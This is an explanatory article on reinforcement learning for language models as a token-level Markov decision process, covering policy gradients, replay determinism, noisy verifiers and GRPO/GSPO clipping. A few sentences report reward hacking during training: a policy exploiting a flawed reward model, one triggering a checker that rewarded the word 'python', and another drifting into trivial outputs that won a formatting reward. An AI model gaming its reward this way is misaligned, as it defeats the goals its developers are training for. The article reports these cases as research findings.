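# Text generation as a deterministic Markov decision process: what changes for reinforcement learning

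## Reinforcement learning and text generation: the basic setup

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, the outcome receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For decades, researchers applied the method mainly to board games, robots and industrial control. They later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, date its first large-scale use on these models to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

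The mathematics of reinforcement learning came over from older applications almost unchanged. But writing text differs from steering a robot because nothing random happens to the text after a language model picks its next word. The new text is the old text plus that word.

### Tokens, models and responses

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary is the finite list of tokens it can use. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) gives vocabulary sizes of about 50,000 for GPT-2 and GPT-3 and 32,000 for T5. A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

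Generation is a loop around that network. The software feeds in the prompt, draws one token at random according to the output probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. The loop stops when the draw produces a special end-of-sequence token, or when the text hits a length limit. The finished text is a sampled response, also known as a rollout. A second run on the same prompt will usually give a different one, because the draws come out differently. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

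$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before it.

Language models first learn by imitating existing text. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next, which requires a correct next token at every position. Often developers have only a judgment of the complete response, such as whether the final answer was right or the code passed its tests, and no information about which tokens contributed to the result. Reinforcement learning can train a model using only that judgment.

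### Markov decision processes

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a numerical reward after each action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The state is the robot's battery level, high or low. The actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, and (when the battery is low) to go and recharge. The same action in the same state can lead to different next states. A search that starts on a high battery leaves it high with probability $\alpha$ and low otherwise, and a search that starts on a low battery may run it flat, which gives a reward of −3.

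A decision process is "Markov" if its state contains everything about the past that affects the future, so that given the current state and action, earlier history has no further effect on what happens next.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode. The return $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ onward, sometimes with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that shrinks later rewards:

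$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Three further quantities compare situations and choices under a given policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid a_t = a,\ s_t = s], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The value $V$ of a state is the average return when the policy continues from that state. The action value $Q$ is the average return when the next action is fixed and the policy chooses every action after it. The advantage $A = Q - V$ measures how much better that action is than the policy's average choice in that state. The advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

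### Text generation as an MDP

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write out the version for text in full. The state is the prompt together with the response tokens so far, in short the prefix. The action is the next token. The language model itself is the policy. The transition glues the token onto the prefix:

$$s_t = (x, y_{<t}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t).$$

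The exception is the end-of-sequence token, which sends the process into an absorbing state, where it stays and receives no further reward. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the process receives a terminal reward equal to the score $R(x,y)$ of the finished response. Implementations with a length limit also end the episode when the response reaches that limit.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call this structure the token-level MDP in *From r to Q*. *Hista and Numca* (2026) writes its transition rule as $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = 1$. The Markov condition holds by construction, since the prefix contains the entire history. Two rollouts from one prompt can still differ, but as Yang and colleagues put it, all of the randomness now comes from the policy. In the robot example, some of it also came from the battery.

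The definitions shrink accordingly. Practitioners usually set $\gamma = 1$, because episodes are finite and nobody wants to penalise a correct answer for arriving at token 900. With a single reward at the end, the return from every position in a response is then the same number, the final score. The value of a prefix becomes

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(x,y) \mid s_t],$$

which is the definition in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026). If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, that is the chance that the current model, continuing from here, ends up correct. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out a further simplification. In general $Q(s,a)$ is an average over the states that might follow. Here only one state can follow, so $Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1})$ with no averaging. Before the last token $r_t$ is zero,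 and the action value of a token is just the value of the prefix it creates.

All of this predates large language models. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) treated the next word as an action and gave a reward only at the end of the sequence, though its state was the network's internal activations. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) treated the tokens so far as the state and defined a value for unfinished outputs. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explicitly stated that the policy is stochastic and the transition deterministic.

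The score $R(x,y)$ comes from one of two main sources. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers train a preference model, also called a reward model, on human comparisons. Annotators see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. Training fits the scores by modelling the probability of that choice as $\sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. For mathematics and code, a verifier can check the final answer or run unit tests. Some developers instead prompt another language model to grade the response. Many set-ups also subtract a small penalty at each token for departing from the reference policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so the reward no longer comes only at the end of the response. In *Lecture 3*, Lambert treats this penalty as critical with a preference model, whose imperfections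 the policy can exploit, and notes that developers often reduce or drop it with a verifier.

### The policy gradient

Training aims to maximise the average score

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network. The usual way to improve a neural network is to compute the gradient of the objective, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest, and take a step. The awkward part is that $\theta$ does not appear in the score. It appears only in the probabilities of the responses, and there are far too many responses to enumerate.

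Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard solution. Let $\tau$ be a whole episode. The identity $\nabla p_\theta(\tau) = p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$ turns the gradient into an average that sampling can estimate:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)].$$

The probability of an episode is a product of the starting probability, the policy's choices and the transitions, so its logarithm is a sum. The starting and transition terms do not contain $\theta$, and their gradients are zero. Only the policy terms survive:

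$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

In Shen and colleagues' derivation, the transition terms disappear because the transitions do not depend on the weights. One sentence in their paper could be read as crediting determinism, but the derivation needs only this weaker condition, which both string concatenation and random transitions can meet. The policy-gradient formula is therefore equally valid in a random environment.

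One more step makes the formula usable. Subtracting a baseline $b(s_t)$, a number that does not depend on the token drawn at $s_t$, leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities in any state always sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to 0. A good baseline does reduce the noise from sampling. With the value $V(s_t)$ as the baseline, the weight on each token becomes, on average, its advantage:

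$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_t A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

This update makes a token more likely at its prefix if it did better than the policy's average there, and less likely if it did worse. The true advantages are unknown in practice, and the widely used algorithms PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate them.

### A two-token example

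These quantities can be computed by hand in a toy example where the vocabulary is A and B. Every response has exactly two tokens, so the length limit ends the response and no end-of-sequence token is needed. The responses AA and BB score 1, while AB and BA score 0. The policy picks A as the first token with probability 0.6. After an A it picks A again with probability 0.5, and after a B it picks A with probability 0.8.

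From the prefix A, the only route to a point is a second A, so $V(\text{A}) = 0.5$. From the prefix B the response needs a second B, which has probability 0.2, so $V(\text{B}) = 0.2$. The value at the start is the average of the two, weighted by how often the policy goes each way:

$$V(\text{start}) = 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.38.$$

The advantage of each token is its action value minus the value of the prefix where the policy chose it.

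| Prefix | Next token | Probability | Action value $Q$ | Value of prefix $V$ | Advantage $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.38 | +0.12 |
| start | B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.38 | −0.18 |
| A | A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| A | B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.8 |

The first B has a negative advantage even though BB is a perfect response. Advantage is relative to the current policy, and this policy usually follows a first B with an A, which lowers the reward. If the model learned to follow B with B every time, $V(\text{B})$ would rise to 1 and B would become the better first choice.

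The policy gradient can be worked out here too. Suppose each of the three choices (at the start, after A, after B) has its own adjustable weight, a log-odds for picking A. Increasing the weight at the start by a small amount changes $\log \pi(\text{A})$ at a rate of 0.4 and $\log \pi(\text{B})$ at a rate of −0.6. The formula then gives

$$0.6 \times 0.12 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times (-0.18) \times (-0.6) = 0.072.$$

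The same calculation, weighted by how often the policy reaches each prefix, gives 0.15 for the choice after A and −0.064 for the choice after B. A small training step therefore makes A more likely as the first token and after an A, and makes B more likely after a B. Both changes to the second token are correct. The first token shifts toward A only because the policy currently does poorly after B, since always writing BB is one of the best policies.

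### What plain text generation leaves out

All six advantages came from arithmetic on a known tree. The soda-can robot's designers could not rely on having one. The robot's battery may or may not run down during a search, the designers may not know the odds, and the robot passes through the same two battery states all day. Standard reinforcement learning developed around environments like this one, which may be random, have unknown dynamics and return to earlier states. In plain text generation, as long as no tool or user inserts text, each token has a fixed, known effect on the text, and no prefix can occur twice within one response because every token makes the text longer.

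That does not make the learning problem easy. In an example from Sutton and Barto's chapter, a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it, and a language model faces vastly more prefixes than it could ever try. But many of the standard methods exist to handle randomness, unknown dynamics and recurring states. When a model is only writing text, how much of these methods is still necessary, what becomes possible that wasn't before, and where is the simplicity of the setting misleading?

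## Checking whether the transitions really are deterministic

In the token-level MDP, the next state is the old text plus the chosen token. In an actual training run, the software may also re-encode the text, delete part of it, truncate it or insert a tool's output. Any of these can make that description wrong, but checking for them takes little effort.

### Describing the state

To satisfy the Markov condition, the state may have to include more than the text. One can start with the list of token IDs (the integers that stand for tokens) in the model's context, then look for two situations where the tokens are identical but the same action leads to different results. Suppose the model sees the same half-finished program in two rollouts, but only one has a needed file on disk. The same command succeeds in one and fails in the other, so the file belongs in the state. The clock, the remaining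 token budget, the contents of a search index and whatever a human user knows but has not typed often belong there too.

Once the search stops turning things up, the test is to repeat the same action from the same state and compare the results. If the next state never varies, the transition is deterministic. People often use that word for one of five other properties, so it helps to keep all six apart:

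- Transitions are deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.
- Transitions are known if the trainer can compute the next state, or its probabilities, without trying the action in the real environment. A dice game is known but random, and a closed-source program can be deterministic but unknown.
- The states form a tree if each one has exactly one history. Chess has known, deterministic rules and is still no tree, because different move orders reach the same position.
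- Restarts are free if the trainer can return to any earlier state at little cost.
- The state is fully observable if the policy sees all of it. A card player who cannot see the other hands lacks this.
- The reward is terminal if the only score comes at the end.

These distinctions matter for a theorem in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which assumes deterministic transitions, a tree, episodes of bounded length and a terminal reward that is either zero or a fixed positive number. The paper computes action values for a policy that picks every token uniformly at random, and proves that always choosing the token with the highest value is optimal. A positive value means that at least one correct answer can still be reached. Because the transitions are deterministic, choosing a token with positive value never rules out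 every correct answer.

The argument fails if transitions are random. Suppose action $a$ leads to a choice between two tokens, one right and one wrong, while action $b$ leads to success 60% of the time, whatever the policy does next. Under the uniformly random policy, $a$ has value 0.5 and $b$ has value 0.6, so the rule picks $b$, even though a policy that chooses the right token after $a$ would succeed every time. The states don't have to form a tree, however, and the argument still holds if several histories lead to the same state, as long as no state can repeat within an episode.

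The table applies the six properties to common settings. For tools and users, the state includes the full transcript.

| Setting | Deterministic | Known | Tree | Free restarts | Fully observable | Terminal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a per-token penalty applies |
| Calculator or isolated code interpreter | Yes, if the code uses no clock, random numbers or network | Yes, by running a copy | Yes | Calculator yes; interpreter needs a snapshot or a rerun | Calculator yes; interpreter may hold unseen files | Designer's choice |
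| Live search | No, results change | No | Yes | Only with saved results | No | Designer's choice |
| Human user | No | No | Yes | No | No | Designer's choice |
| Summarised or trimmed context, taken as the state | Yes with a fixed rule; no if another model samples the summary | Yes with a fixed rule | No, different histories can leave the same text | Yes, from a saved full record | No, if deleted text still matters | Designer's choice |

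Live search results and human replies can make transitions random, but the states still form a tree if text is only ever appended to the transcript, because each transcript then has only one possible history. Trimming the context can break the tree even when transitions are deterministic, because different histories can leave the same trimmed text.

### Random and wrong scores

Even for a plain response, the policy samples its tokens at random, and the same response may receive different scores. He et al. describe the reward in a typical verifiable task as deterministic, which is right when a program compares the final answer with a key. It can be wrong when a language model samples its verdict, or when a test is flaky, meaning it passes or fails on the same code depending on timing or machine load.

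A random score leaves the transitions alone. Suppose a checker rejects a correct response with probability $\delta_{\text{FN}}$ and accepts a wrong one with probability $\delta_{\text{FP}}$, independently of everything else. If $R$ is the true score, 0 or 1, the average score $r$ for a given response is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid x,y] = \delta_{\text{FP}} + J\,R(x,y), \qquad J = 1 - \delta_{\text{FN}} - \delta_{\text{FP}}.$$

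The checker therefore multiplies every advantage by $J$. In the two-token example with $\delta_{\text{FP}} = 0.7$ and $\delta_{\text{FN}} = 0$, $J$ is 0.3. The advantage of a second B after a first B falls from 0.8 to 0.24. The other five advantages shrink by the same factor, and all six keep their signs.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to a whole training run with GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt and divides by the spread of their scores. They track $p$, the probability of a wrong response. In the simplest case, with one kind of right response and one kind of wrong one, they obtain

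$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the noisy scores. If $J$ is positive, errors die out. If it is zero, nothing moves on average, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. On this account a noisy but informative checker changes the rate of learning and leaves its fate alone.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and no penalty for diverging from the reference policy. They flipped the unit-test verdicts at random and ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of validation problems on the first attempt.

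| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The boundary appeared at $J = 0$, as the theory predicted. The evidence for the claim about fate is weaker because training stopped after 1,410 steps. The results show that noise lowers accuracy on a fixed training budget, but not that the noisy runs would have caught up. The two runs at $J = 0.3$ don't fit the theory well. Under its late-time formula, errors fall as $1/t^2$ without false negatives and only as $1/t$ with them, so the run whose checker makes only false positives should eventually have the lower error. In the experiment it did worse, which counts against the formula, although Rad and colleagues cite the result as support.

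Assuming independent flips is also optimistic. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that an error's structure matters more than its frequency. In one experiment they describe, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a similar error that occurred only half the time. A perfectly repeatable error can thus do more damage than a random one, because the policy can learn to trigger it.

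Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, make a related objection to random-flip models, which is that practical verifiers are usually fixed rules and a wrong answer key is wrong every time. They re-examined a dataset of supposedly incorrect answers that earlier work had used to argue for robustness, and found that at least 16% were correct. After they removed those, training on the remaining wrong answers gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on clean data. How much error a run tolerates also depends on the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models on mathematics and science tolerated up to 70% corrupted labels, while Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, deteriorated at 50%.

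### Software that rewrites the text

Different token sequences can decode to the same text. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) gives the example of a model that generates "Hel" and then "lo". If the software saves the string "Hello" and later encodes it again, the tokenizer produces the single token "Hello", and the trainer computes the probability of a token the model never chose. For the same reason, the state has to be a list of token IDs. If it were a string, "Hel" plus "lo" and the single token "Hello" would lead to the same state, and the states would no longer form a tree.

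Tool calls add more opportunities for this because the software around the model parses each call into a data structure and later turns it back into text. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026) describes a case where `false` came back as `False`, and another where a repair function could change `Bash` to `bash`. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* notes that some parsers silently fix broken JSON. The model's formatting error is then missing from the record, so training cannot correct it.

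Chat templates, the scripts that turn a list of messages into one sequence for the model, can make much larger changes. According to LMSYS, the default templates for the reasoning models Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete any reasoning written before the last user message. Some agent programs, such as Terminus-2, present terminal output as user messages, so each new output causes the template to delete the reasoning that led to it. The deletion seems harmless in an ordinary chat.

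None of this is random. A template applies the same rule every time, but the rule is no longer "append". For a rollout to be one growing text, the context $c_{k+1}$ at each model call must satisfy

$$c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus y_k \oplus o_k,$$

where $\oplus$ joins token sequences, $y_k$ is the model's last output and $o_k$ is the newly inserted text. The simplest fix is to keep the original token IDs and encode only the new text. vLLM, a widely used inference engine (software that runs a model to generate text), can return those IDs on request. A developer who wants the deletions, perhaps to save space, can record the exact context of every call and treat the run as the last row of the table.

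Length limits are easier to miss because nothing visible changes. In a plain response with one fixed token limit, the prefix length determines how many tokens remain. This no longer holds if the limit differs between runs, is measured in seconds, or covers a conversation whose early turns are no longer in the prefix. In those cases, the state should include the remaining budget. For example, a half-finished proof that has used 3,900 tokens is nearly worthless under a limit of 4,000 but may be promising under a limit of 8,000. Restarting from a saved prefix with a fresh budget also changes the task, and will usually make the prefix look better than it was.

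Cut-off responses affect the score too. Rad and colleagues note that their training software gave these responses a score of zero, which they count as a source of false negatives. But zero is the right score if the real task has the same length limit, because the model didn't give an answer within it.

### Why identical text can get different probabilities

An ordinary inference engine may produce different responses from the same token IDs, weights and random seed because of rounding.

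Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each small addition rounds away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A language model performs a huge number of such sums for each token. The engine running the model processes many requests together in a batch, and the batch's size partly determines which routines it uses and therefore how the sums are grouped. As a result, another user's request can change the last digits of a probability. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), following an analysis by Horace He at Thinking Machines, identifies varying batch size as the largest source of these differences.

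How the engine processed a prefix also matters. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detent* that an engine that reads 100 tokens at once and then generates another 50 will group its sums differently from one that reads all 150 at once. This usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is generated, and everything after it may differ. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on the SGLang engine, the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed.

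It is tempting to call this a random environment. But the rounding acts before the token is chosen. Writing $B$ for the state of the batch, the engine samples from

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t; B), \qquad\text{and then}\qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t).$$

The batch $B$ affects only the first step, choosing the token. The engine therefore runs a slightly different policy each time, which is a numerical problem, but the transitions remain deterministic because the same prefix and token give the same next prefix in any batch. A tool that returns different results to the same query does make the transitions stochastic, because the variation comes after the action.

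### How much replay noise matters

Many methods for finding the decisive tokens in a response branch from an earlier prefix, usually by feeding the saved tokens back in as a new prompt. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how much the results depend on that shortcut.

For each school mathematics problem, Matteson sampled eight responses, picked tokens where the model had nearly chosen something else, and compared each with its best alternative. In the main configuration, the model wrote four continuations after each of the two tokens, and the credit estimate was the difference in their success rates. Matteson computed every estimate three times with the same random seeds. The first pass resumed from the cache, which is the engine's stored internal state from the original generation. The second repeated the first to show how much the measurement varied by itself, which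 Matteson calls the replica floor. The third cleared the cache and fed the tokens in again.

In the main configuration, re-feeding changed the sign of the estimate (positive, negative or zero) in 33.8% of 636 cases, while a plain repeat changed it in 15.1%. Across six configurations and three models, the plain repeat changed the sign in 9% to 23% of cases, and re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points. These figures include every case where any of the three passes gave a nonzero estimate, which somewhat favours finding changes under re-feeding. Counting only cases that were nonzero in the first pass reduced the increase from re-feeding to between 7 and 21 points.

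Those percentages make the problem look worse than it is. With four continuations per token, success rates move in steps of a quarter, and most of the changes were estimates moving to or from zero. Estimates switched between positive and negative in 3.9% of cases in the main configuration, against 1.1% for the repeat. The average shift was indistinguishable from zero. Four continuations are also very few. If the chance of success is near one half, sampling alone gives the difference between two success rates a standard error of about 0.35. Once rounding flips one token, the shared seed no longer keeps the runs matched, and the engine is in effect drawing a new sample.

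So these differences matter little for a method that averages over many branches, but they do matter for one that picks out individual tokens. When Matteson selected the tokens whose estimates had an absolute value of at least 0.5, the re-fed and resumed selections had a Jaccard overlap (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either selection) of 0.68, compared with 0.84 between the two resumed passes.

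Matteson then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. All three passes now matched bit for bit at all 395 tokens tested. This is good evidence that rounding caused the differences, though the check covered only one configuration, and the whole study used one dataset and one engine version. Matteson develops a tool for saving model states, so he has an interest in one of his recommendations, but he prefers the kernels, which other people built.

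Batch invariance used to slow generation substantially. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34% in September 2025, and *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. In *BlockLock* (2026), vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled latency, while keeping the shape of the batch fixed added only 5.4–6.9%. Xin and colleagues reduced the time per token to 1.04–1.17 times that of the standard engine, and their seeded rollouts replayed exactly in different batches. By November 2026, the slowdown was no longer a strong reason to avoid exact replay in a diagnostic run.

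### A replay test

The following test needs a few dozen finished rollouts and a log of each model call that includes the input and output token IDs, seed, sampling settings, remaining budget, tool replies and final score.

1. Check that each context equals the previous context, plus the model's output, plus the new text. The first mismatch usually identifies the template or parser responsible.
2. Restore the starting state, including files and databases, and force the logged tokens instead of sampling. Run the tools again and compare their replies. Repeat this on another day, since a search index may not change within an hour. A different reply means that the transition is random or that the state description is missing something. To find out which, restore a complete snapshot and try again.
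3. Score each finished response 20 times. Any variation is reward noise. Agreement does not show that the scorer is right, so have a person or a stronger checker examine a sample of both passes and failures.
4. Continue from the same prefix with different remaining budgets. If the success rate changes, either include the budget in the state or keep it fixed.
5. Generate from the same token IDs with the same seed, first alone, then in a large batch, then with the cache cleared. Run each condition twice and compare both the tokens and their probabilities. The differences within a condition are the replica floor. If batch-invariant kernels remove all the differences, they came from rounding.

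If 100 independent replays show no difference, the true rate of differences could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Rare failures, such as a tool that times out once in a thousand calls, are easier to find in the log of the full training run.

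## Choosing the unit of action: token, step or whole response

The token-level MDP treats a 900-token answer as 900 actions. The whole answer can also be treated as a single action. The model sees the prompt, produces a complete response and receives a score, and the episode ends. This is a contextual bandit, a problem with one choice per episode, and the prompt is the context. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines both versions, and the response-level one needs no transitions. A developer can also divide the response into steps, such as the lines of a proof, and treat each step as an action.

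A response can count as one action because the model receives no outside input while generating it. If a user replied halfway through, the probability of the full transcript would depend on the user as well as the model.

### Why the gradient is the same

Suppose first that every response comes from the current policy, which is called on-policy training. If the whole response is the action, the policy gradient weights $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ by the score. The logarithm splits into a sum over tokens:

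$$R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The right-hand side is the token-level formula with every token weighted by the final score. The two sides are equal for each sampled response, not just on average. Grouping tokens into steps groups the terms of the sum without changing its value.

In the two-token example, the policy writes AA with probability 0.3 and BB with probability 0.08, and only these two responses earn a reward, of 1 each. If we treat each response as one action, the gradient for the choice of first token is $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.08 \times (-0.6) = 0.072$, the same as with token advantages.

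The token view does allow a different baseline at each prefix, which affects only the noise in the gradient.

### Reusing responses from an older policy

Generating text is slow, so a training run often samples a large batch of responses, divides it into mini-batches and updates the model after each one. By the second update the policy has changed, but the responses still come from the old one. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old. The probability of a whole episode also includes the starting probability and the transition probabilities, but these appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. What remains is a product over tokens,

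$$\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau)}=\prod_t w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the probability of token $a_t$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

As with the policy gradient, this does not depend on determinism. The transition probabilities cancel even if the transitions are random or their probabilities are unknown, as long as those probabilities are the same under both policies.

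The remaining ratio can still be very large. If the new policy makes each token of a 5,000-token response just 0.1% more likely, the ratio is $1.001^{5000} \approx 148$. If it makes each token 0.1% less likely, the ratio is about 0.007. When responses are weighted by ratios like these, a few can dominate the average for a batch. These figures assume that all the token probabilities change in the same direction. Independent fluctuations of 0.1% would mostly cancel, and the ratio would typically stay within about 7% of 1. But a training update that reinforces a response tends to raise the probabilities of many of its tokens together, which can move the ratio much further from 1.

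The alternative is to weight each token's gradient by that token's own ratio, which stays near 1. Han and Hu show that this changes what the estimator measures. Without clipping, the whole-response ratio gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $J$, the true average score. The token ratio gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a surrogate,

$$\hat J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{old}},\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)\big],$$

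where $d_{\text{old}}$ counts how often the old policy reaches each prefix. The surrogate lets the new policy choose the next token, but it takes the prefixes from the old policy and assumes that the old policy will also write the rest. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise concludes that a correct gradient needs a further adjustment for the prefixes.

The two-token example shows how much this can matter. Suppose training on an earlier mini-batch raised the probability that the model follows a first B with another B from 20% to 80%, and changed nothing else. The value of the prefix B is then 0.8, compared with 0.5 for A, so B should become more likely as the first token. The true gradient for the start is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times (0.5 - 0.8) = -0.072$.

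In the old samples, 8% are BB, but the new policy produces BB four times as often. With the whole-response ratio, the average estimate is $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.08 \times 4 \times (-0.6) = -0.072$, which is correct. The token-level estimator gives the first token a ratio of 1, because that token's own probability hasn't changed. Its average estimate is still +0.072, which pushes the first token's probability in the wrong direction. A single real update would normally change the policy far less than in this example, and the two gradients are nearly equal when the new policy is close to the old one.

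### Clipping tokens or whole responses

PPO and GRPO try to keep the new policy close to the old one by clipping. For a token with ratio $w$ and advantage $A$, they maximise

$$\min\big(wA,\ \operatorname{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

A token's gradient is zero if $A$ is positive and $w$ already exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, or if $A$ is negative and $w$ is already below $1-\varepsilon$, because moving the token's probability further from its value under the old policy would not increase the surrogate objective. This is a rough substitute for a trust region, the neighbourhood of the old policy where the surrogate is reliable.

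The rule doesn't limit a large $w$ when $A$ is negative, so $w$ can multiply the gradient of a bad response. Liu and colleagues saw GRPO and two related methods collapse while training a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. GRPO remained stable when they also capped the ratio at 3 for negative advantages. Removing the ratio from the loss also worked, but without clipping, which affected only about 1% of ratios, the model drifted into trivial outputs that received the reward for correct formatting.

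Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, moved the clipping from tokens to whole responses. Since the reward applies to the whole response, they argue, the optimisation should too. Their method, GSPO, uses the ratio

$$s(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. All tokens in a response receive the same weight $s$, and clipping removes either the whole response or none of it. In their experiments the clip range was 0.9997 to 1.0004, while GRPO's was 0.8 to 1.27 for each token. On the first mini-batch, where every ratio is 1, GSPO and GRPO compute the same update.

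The table returns to the 5,000-token response with a ratio of 1.001 at every token, and assumes that its advantage is positive.

| Correction | Weight on each token's gradient | Unbiased, without clipping, for |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response ratio | 148 | Gradient of the true objective |
| Token ratio | 1.001, inside GRPO's clip range | Gradient of the surrogate |
| GSPO's ratio | 0, since 1.001 is outside GSPO's clip range | Neither |

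Despite its name, GSPO does not use the whole-response estimator that Han and Hu show to be unbiased. At the upper clip limit, the full ratio for a 5,000-token response is $1.0004^{5000} \approx 7.4$, but GSPO uses the 5,000th root of that ratio, 1.0004, as the weight. Zheng and colleagues take the root to reduce variance and to let one clip range serve responses of every length. They also argue that GRPO's token ratios cannot correct the distribution because each rests on a single sampled token at its prefix. This theoretical argument is weaker, because an importance weight is unbiased even with one sample, and averaging over the batch reduces the noise.

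Their experiment is better evidence. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with four mini-batches per batch, GSPO reached higher training accuracy and benchmark scores than a tuned GRPO for the same compute, while clipping roughly a hundred times as many tokens. This does not show that the sequence-level weight caused the improvement, because any weight inside GSPO's clip range is within 0.04% of 1 and has almost no effect. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on a mathematics dataset, the learning curves mostly overlapped when the weights were removed and the whole-response clipping was kept. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that GSPO works as a plain policy gradient with a strict rule for discarding responses.

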